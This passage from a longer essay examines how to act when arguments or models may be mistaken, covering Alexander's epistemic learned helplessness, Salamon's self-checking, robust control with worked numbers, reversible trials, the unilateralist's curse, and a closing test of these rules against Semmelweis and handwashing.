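In the top row, the reader learns nothing and should not change their belief. Alexander's refusal to admit "even the slightest possibility" of being wrong is exactly right only in that row, though it is a very small mistake in the 60 per cent row. Small mistakes can add up, because ten independent arguments, each with a ratio of 1.5, should raise the belief from 1 per cent to about 37 per cent. Ten arguments from one advocate who has picked the most persuasive should raise it much less.

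The policy also leaves people with whatever they believed before. Alexander mentions that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. A law student who commented on the essay cited the US Supreme Court's 1927 decision to uphold compulsory sterilisation. The scientific and legal arguments for it seemed excellent at the time, and eight of the nine justices accepted them. Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic, dissented without giving reasons. If his religion led him to reject the arguments, it kept him from making the majority's mistake. But a layman who followed Alexander's other rule and trusted the professors would have sided with the majority.

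Alexander suggests that clever engineers may be drawn to terrorism because nobody has ever out-argued them, so they never learned to distrust a good argument. But this should apply just as well to mathematicians and physicists, whom Gambetta and Hertog found far less often than engineers among violent Islamists. Alexander admits that people who never learn to ignore arguments, though more likely to become terrorists or cranks, are also the only people who can discover that something everyone believes is false.

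In later writing, Alexander kept most of this advice but argued against always refusing to consider conspiracy theories. "Trust the experts" is easy to exploit, because anyone with something to sell can pose as an expert. People who promoted the drug ivermectin for Covid could point to published studies, specialists and senators. He still told beginners to trust experts and prestigious institutions over their own judgement, but he also advised them to study how false theories persuade people, and to tolerate having no answer to an argument until they learn more. In the formula, this practice makes false theories less convincing, which raises the ratio and makes listening worthwhile. Some readers worried that rebutting a theory in detail also makes it look more respectable.

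### Learning when a theory fails

Salamon wanted people to go on reasoning but to learn where their reasoning goes wrong. *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* compares it to a friend who is often mistaken. A person who knows the friend's weak subjects can listen safely. (A footnote mentions studies suggesting that people cannot fully discount advice they know to be bad. Salamon thought that keeping track of the friend's record should at least help.)

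Most of Salamon's remedies are ways to keep that record or to get another opinion from oneself. She suggests comparing how different groups act with the results they get, without assuming that a practice is foolish because its followers explain it badly, or wise because it is old. She also recommends building safeguards into plans, and resources that would still be useful if the plan failed. People should consult their gut expectations too. Someone touring Stalin's Russia might defend Communism in every conversation and still have a sinking feeling, and she would have them ask what the feeling is about. Ordinary wants can guide people in the same way, since someone confused about the foundations of ethics still wants to pull a baby off a railway track.

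When several lines of argument conflict, she advises looking for more information rather than taking a vote, because the conflict is a sign of confusion. This is close to Cotton-Barratt's view and suits someone who has time, whereas Karnofsky's weighing is for someone who has to choose today.

One of her rules seems to contradict Alexander's. If you know that reading books in favour of some view would move you towards it, she writes, you should move towards it already. Her rule rests on the principle that a consistent person's belief today equals the average of what they expect to believe tomorrow. But the reader can satisfy that principle either by changing their mind now or by resolving not to be moved by the books. A commenter thought that enough immersion in almost any subject would change his beliefs, whether or not they were true. If so, his being persuaded is no evidence that a view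 is true, and he should follow Alexander's rule. Another commenter had studied Scientology closely since 1995 and felt no pull towards it. If a different set of books did persuade a reader like that, it would be some evidence for the view in those books.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who practise these skills make better decisions. The skills also depend on honest self-observation, which the overconfident participants in the experiments on misguided learning largely lacked.

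### Preparing for the worst case

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a method from control engineering for people who have a model but do not trust it. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend it to people who have several models and fear that all of them are wrong. With a single model, the method scores each option by

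the lowest value, over all alternative probabilities p, of: expected value under p + λ × D(p, model)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that appears in Berk's theorem. The decision-maker imagines an opponent who can change the model's probabilities to make the option look bad, but who incurs a penalty for each change, with λ setting the size of the penalty. If λ is large, the opponent makes only small changes, so the decision-maker trusts the model almost completely.

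Suppose a model gives a new plan a 99 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, while a familiar plan is certain to gain 7.

| λ | Chance of loss in the worst case | Score of the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust) | 1% | 8.9 |
| 100 | 2.9% | 8.0 |
| 50 | 8.4% | 6.1 |
| 20 | 71% | −14.7 |

Someone who fully trusts the model chooses the new plan, but someone who uses λ = 50 chooses the familiar one, even with no particular reason to think the model is wrong. The method lowers the new plan's score because that plan's results depend on the model being right about a rare disaster.

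The choice of λ can therefore determine the decision, but the theory does not specify its value. Sims argues in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* that worst-case methods are only convenient approximations to ordinary decision theory, in which a person settles on one set of probabilities and maximises expected value. On this view, a person who acts as though the chance of loss were 8.4 per cent should ask whether they would seriously believe that probability. If not, they are being too cautious, or λ is too low.

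The method protects people who have underestimated a danger but not those who have ruled it out. D is infinite for any alternative that gives some probability to an event with zero probability under the model, so the imaginary opponent can never choose that alternative. Bayesian updating has the same limitation, since it cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) reports a related complaint from the economists Levin and Williams that most applications to central banking consider only models close to a single favourite. Real policymakers are unsure which of several very different models to use, so the robustness may be "somewhat illusory".

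Preparing for the worst can call for larger steps as well as smaller ones. In 1967 the economist William Brainard studied a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy works. If its effect averages 1 with a standard deviation of s, the best response to a gap is to aim to close only 1 / (1 + s²) of it, or 80 per cent when s is 0.5, because a larger dose would add too much randomness. But if the policymaker fears that a problem may last longer than the model predicts, a bolder response may be safer, since doing too little could let the problem keep growing. *Policymaking under uncertainty* finds that traditional and robust methods both lead to gradual steps in Brainard's setting and to aggressive ones in some others.

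Welch could have used worst-case reasoning to justify his raid. If the rumour was true, the worst result of staying at home was that children would go on suffering. It would have helped him only if he had also considered the worst result of walking into a restaurant with a rifle.

### Steps that can be undone

Someone who doubts a model can often choose an action that loses little if the model is wrong. Suppose a plan has a 95 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 100, and cannot be reversed. Acting at once yields 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 on average. Running a small trial first, which reduces the payoff by 1 and shows whether the plan works, yields 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 on average, because the planner can drop the plan if the trial fails.

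The trial is also less sensitive to a false premise. If the real chance of failure is 20 per cent, acting at once is worth −12, while the trial is still worth 7. Welch's friend recommended a trial of this sort when he suggested taking a camera.

Testing first isn't always worth the delay. If the delay in this example halves the benefit, the trial is worth only 3.75, and it's better to act at once. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, since people may die in the meantime.

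A step that looks reversible may not be. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting, and reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied until they were destroying large areas of farmland. Even when a step can be reversed, a person needs some sign that they should reverse it. Henrich's imaginary mother could have returned to the full cassava procedure any day, but her family seemed healthy for years.

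### When anyone can act alone

Austin is one of the examples in Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Many people could have brought rabbits to Australia, and it took only one who thought it a good idea. Suppose several people can each start a project that would affect everyone, and all of them want what is best. The project is really worth −1, and each person's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Each then has a probability p of about 16 per cent of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one of N people starts it is

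1 − (1 − p)^N

which is about 50 per cent for four people, 82 per cent for ten and 97 per cent for twenty. This is the optimiser's curse with the roles changed. When many people consider one option, the person who acts tends to be someone who has overvalued it.

Pizzagate is a good example of the curse. YouGov's poll suggests that over 80 million American adults thought the rumour was at least probably true. If only one in ten million of them judged an armed raid to be right, that would be about eight people, and someone would almost certainly try it.

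Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. One way to do this is to share and discuss their evidence, if that is practical and safe. Another is to raise their standards privately, as a sensible bidder in an auction bids below their own estimate because the winner has usually overestimated the prize. If projects vary in value around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates have the same errors as before, two people should each act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and four people only if theirs is above 1.

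People can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as "comply in action, defy in thought". If five people considered the harmful project above, a majority would wrongly approve it about 3 per cent of the time, compared with a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them would go ahead alone. If a vote isn't possible, each person can imagine how a vote would turn out. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because that person's estimate is no more likely to be too high than too low. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could meet, and at Asilomar the next year they agreed on guidelines for resuming it.

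The same arithmetic applies to vetoes of good projects. If any one of five people can veto a project whose true value is 1, there is a 58 per cent chance that somebody will. Under the principle, people should therefore also be slower to obstruct something when everyone else wants it.

The reliability of a vote depends on who votes. Limiting it to people who could carry out the project favours the project, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* added that if 90 per cent of people get their opinion from one guru, the majority reflects only one judgement. In that case, as with any information cascade, a minority who disagree after thinking independently may be the better guide.

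That essay's main objection is historical. It lists people who did good by acting alone, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Semmelweis, and quotes a 2013 draft in which Bostrom and colleagues admitted that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church. In the published version, they concede that important progress often came from mavericks, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have corrected an opposite bias. The essay answers that the pressure to conform remains strong, so another rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress.

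Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that existing institutions already handle many of these cases. A researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. A founder whose company will probably fail may still be useful to society. The curse matters most where no such safeguards exist, as with rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies. When companies began to add lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments had no effective system for catching pollution, so the designer should have been far more careful than the law required.

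### Which rules would have blocked handwashing?

Several of these procedures would have kept a Viennese doctor in 1847 from believing Semmelweis. Under learned helplessness, he would have stayed with the accepted theories, however good the argument about corpses sounded. A cluster thinker takes expert opinion seriously, and most experts disagreed with Semmelweis.

But even a doctor who doubted the theory had reason to wash his hands. Suppose he gave it only the 1.5 per cent chance from the table above, and that washing would close the gap of 6.6 percentage points between the two clinics' death rates if the theory was true. Washing would then save on average about one mother in every thousand, and would require some chlorinated lime and a few minutes. The worst-case method also favours washing, because at worst it would waste effort, while not washing could lead to thousands of deaths. A preference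 for reversible steps supports the same choice.

Most doctors would probably have voted no, so the imagined vote might well have blocked the order. But the principle of conformity is meant for actions that one person can impose on everyone. Semmelweis's order applied to one clinic, other hospitals could go on as before, and anybody could compare the results. A stricter rule, under which nobody may depart from common practice until the profession agrees, would have prevented the trial that produced the best evidence. The doctors Alexander praises, who wait for repeated studies before they change what they do, depend on someone to run the first study.

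People also chose the case of Semmelweis because he was right, and Science-Based Medicine calls the usual story of the ignored genius "conventional mythology". A fair test of any rule would have to include the mavericks whose orders killed patients. At the same hospital, Boër's successor brought corpses into the training of doctors, and more mothers began to die. Learned helplessness would probably not have stopped him, and neither would a vote of his colleagues, since anatomy was a respectable part of medicine. But he could have treated the change as a trial and gone back to Boër's practice when deaths rose.
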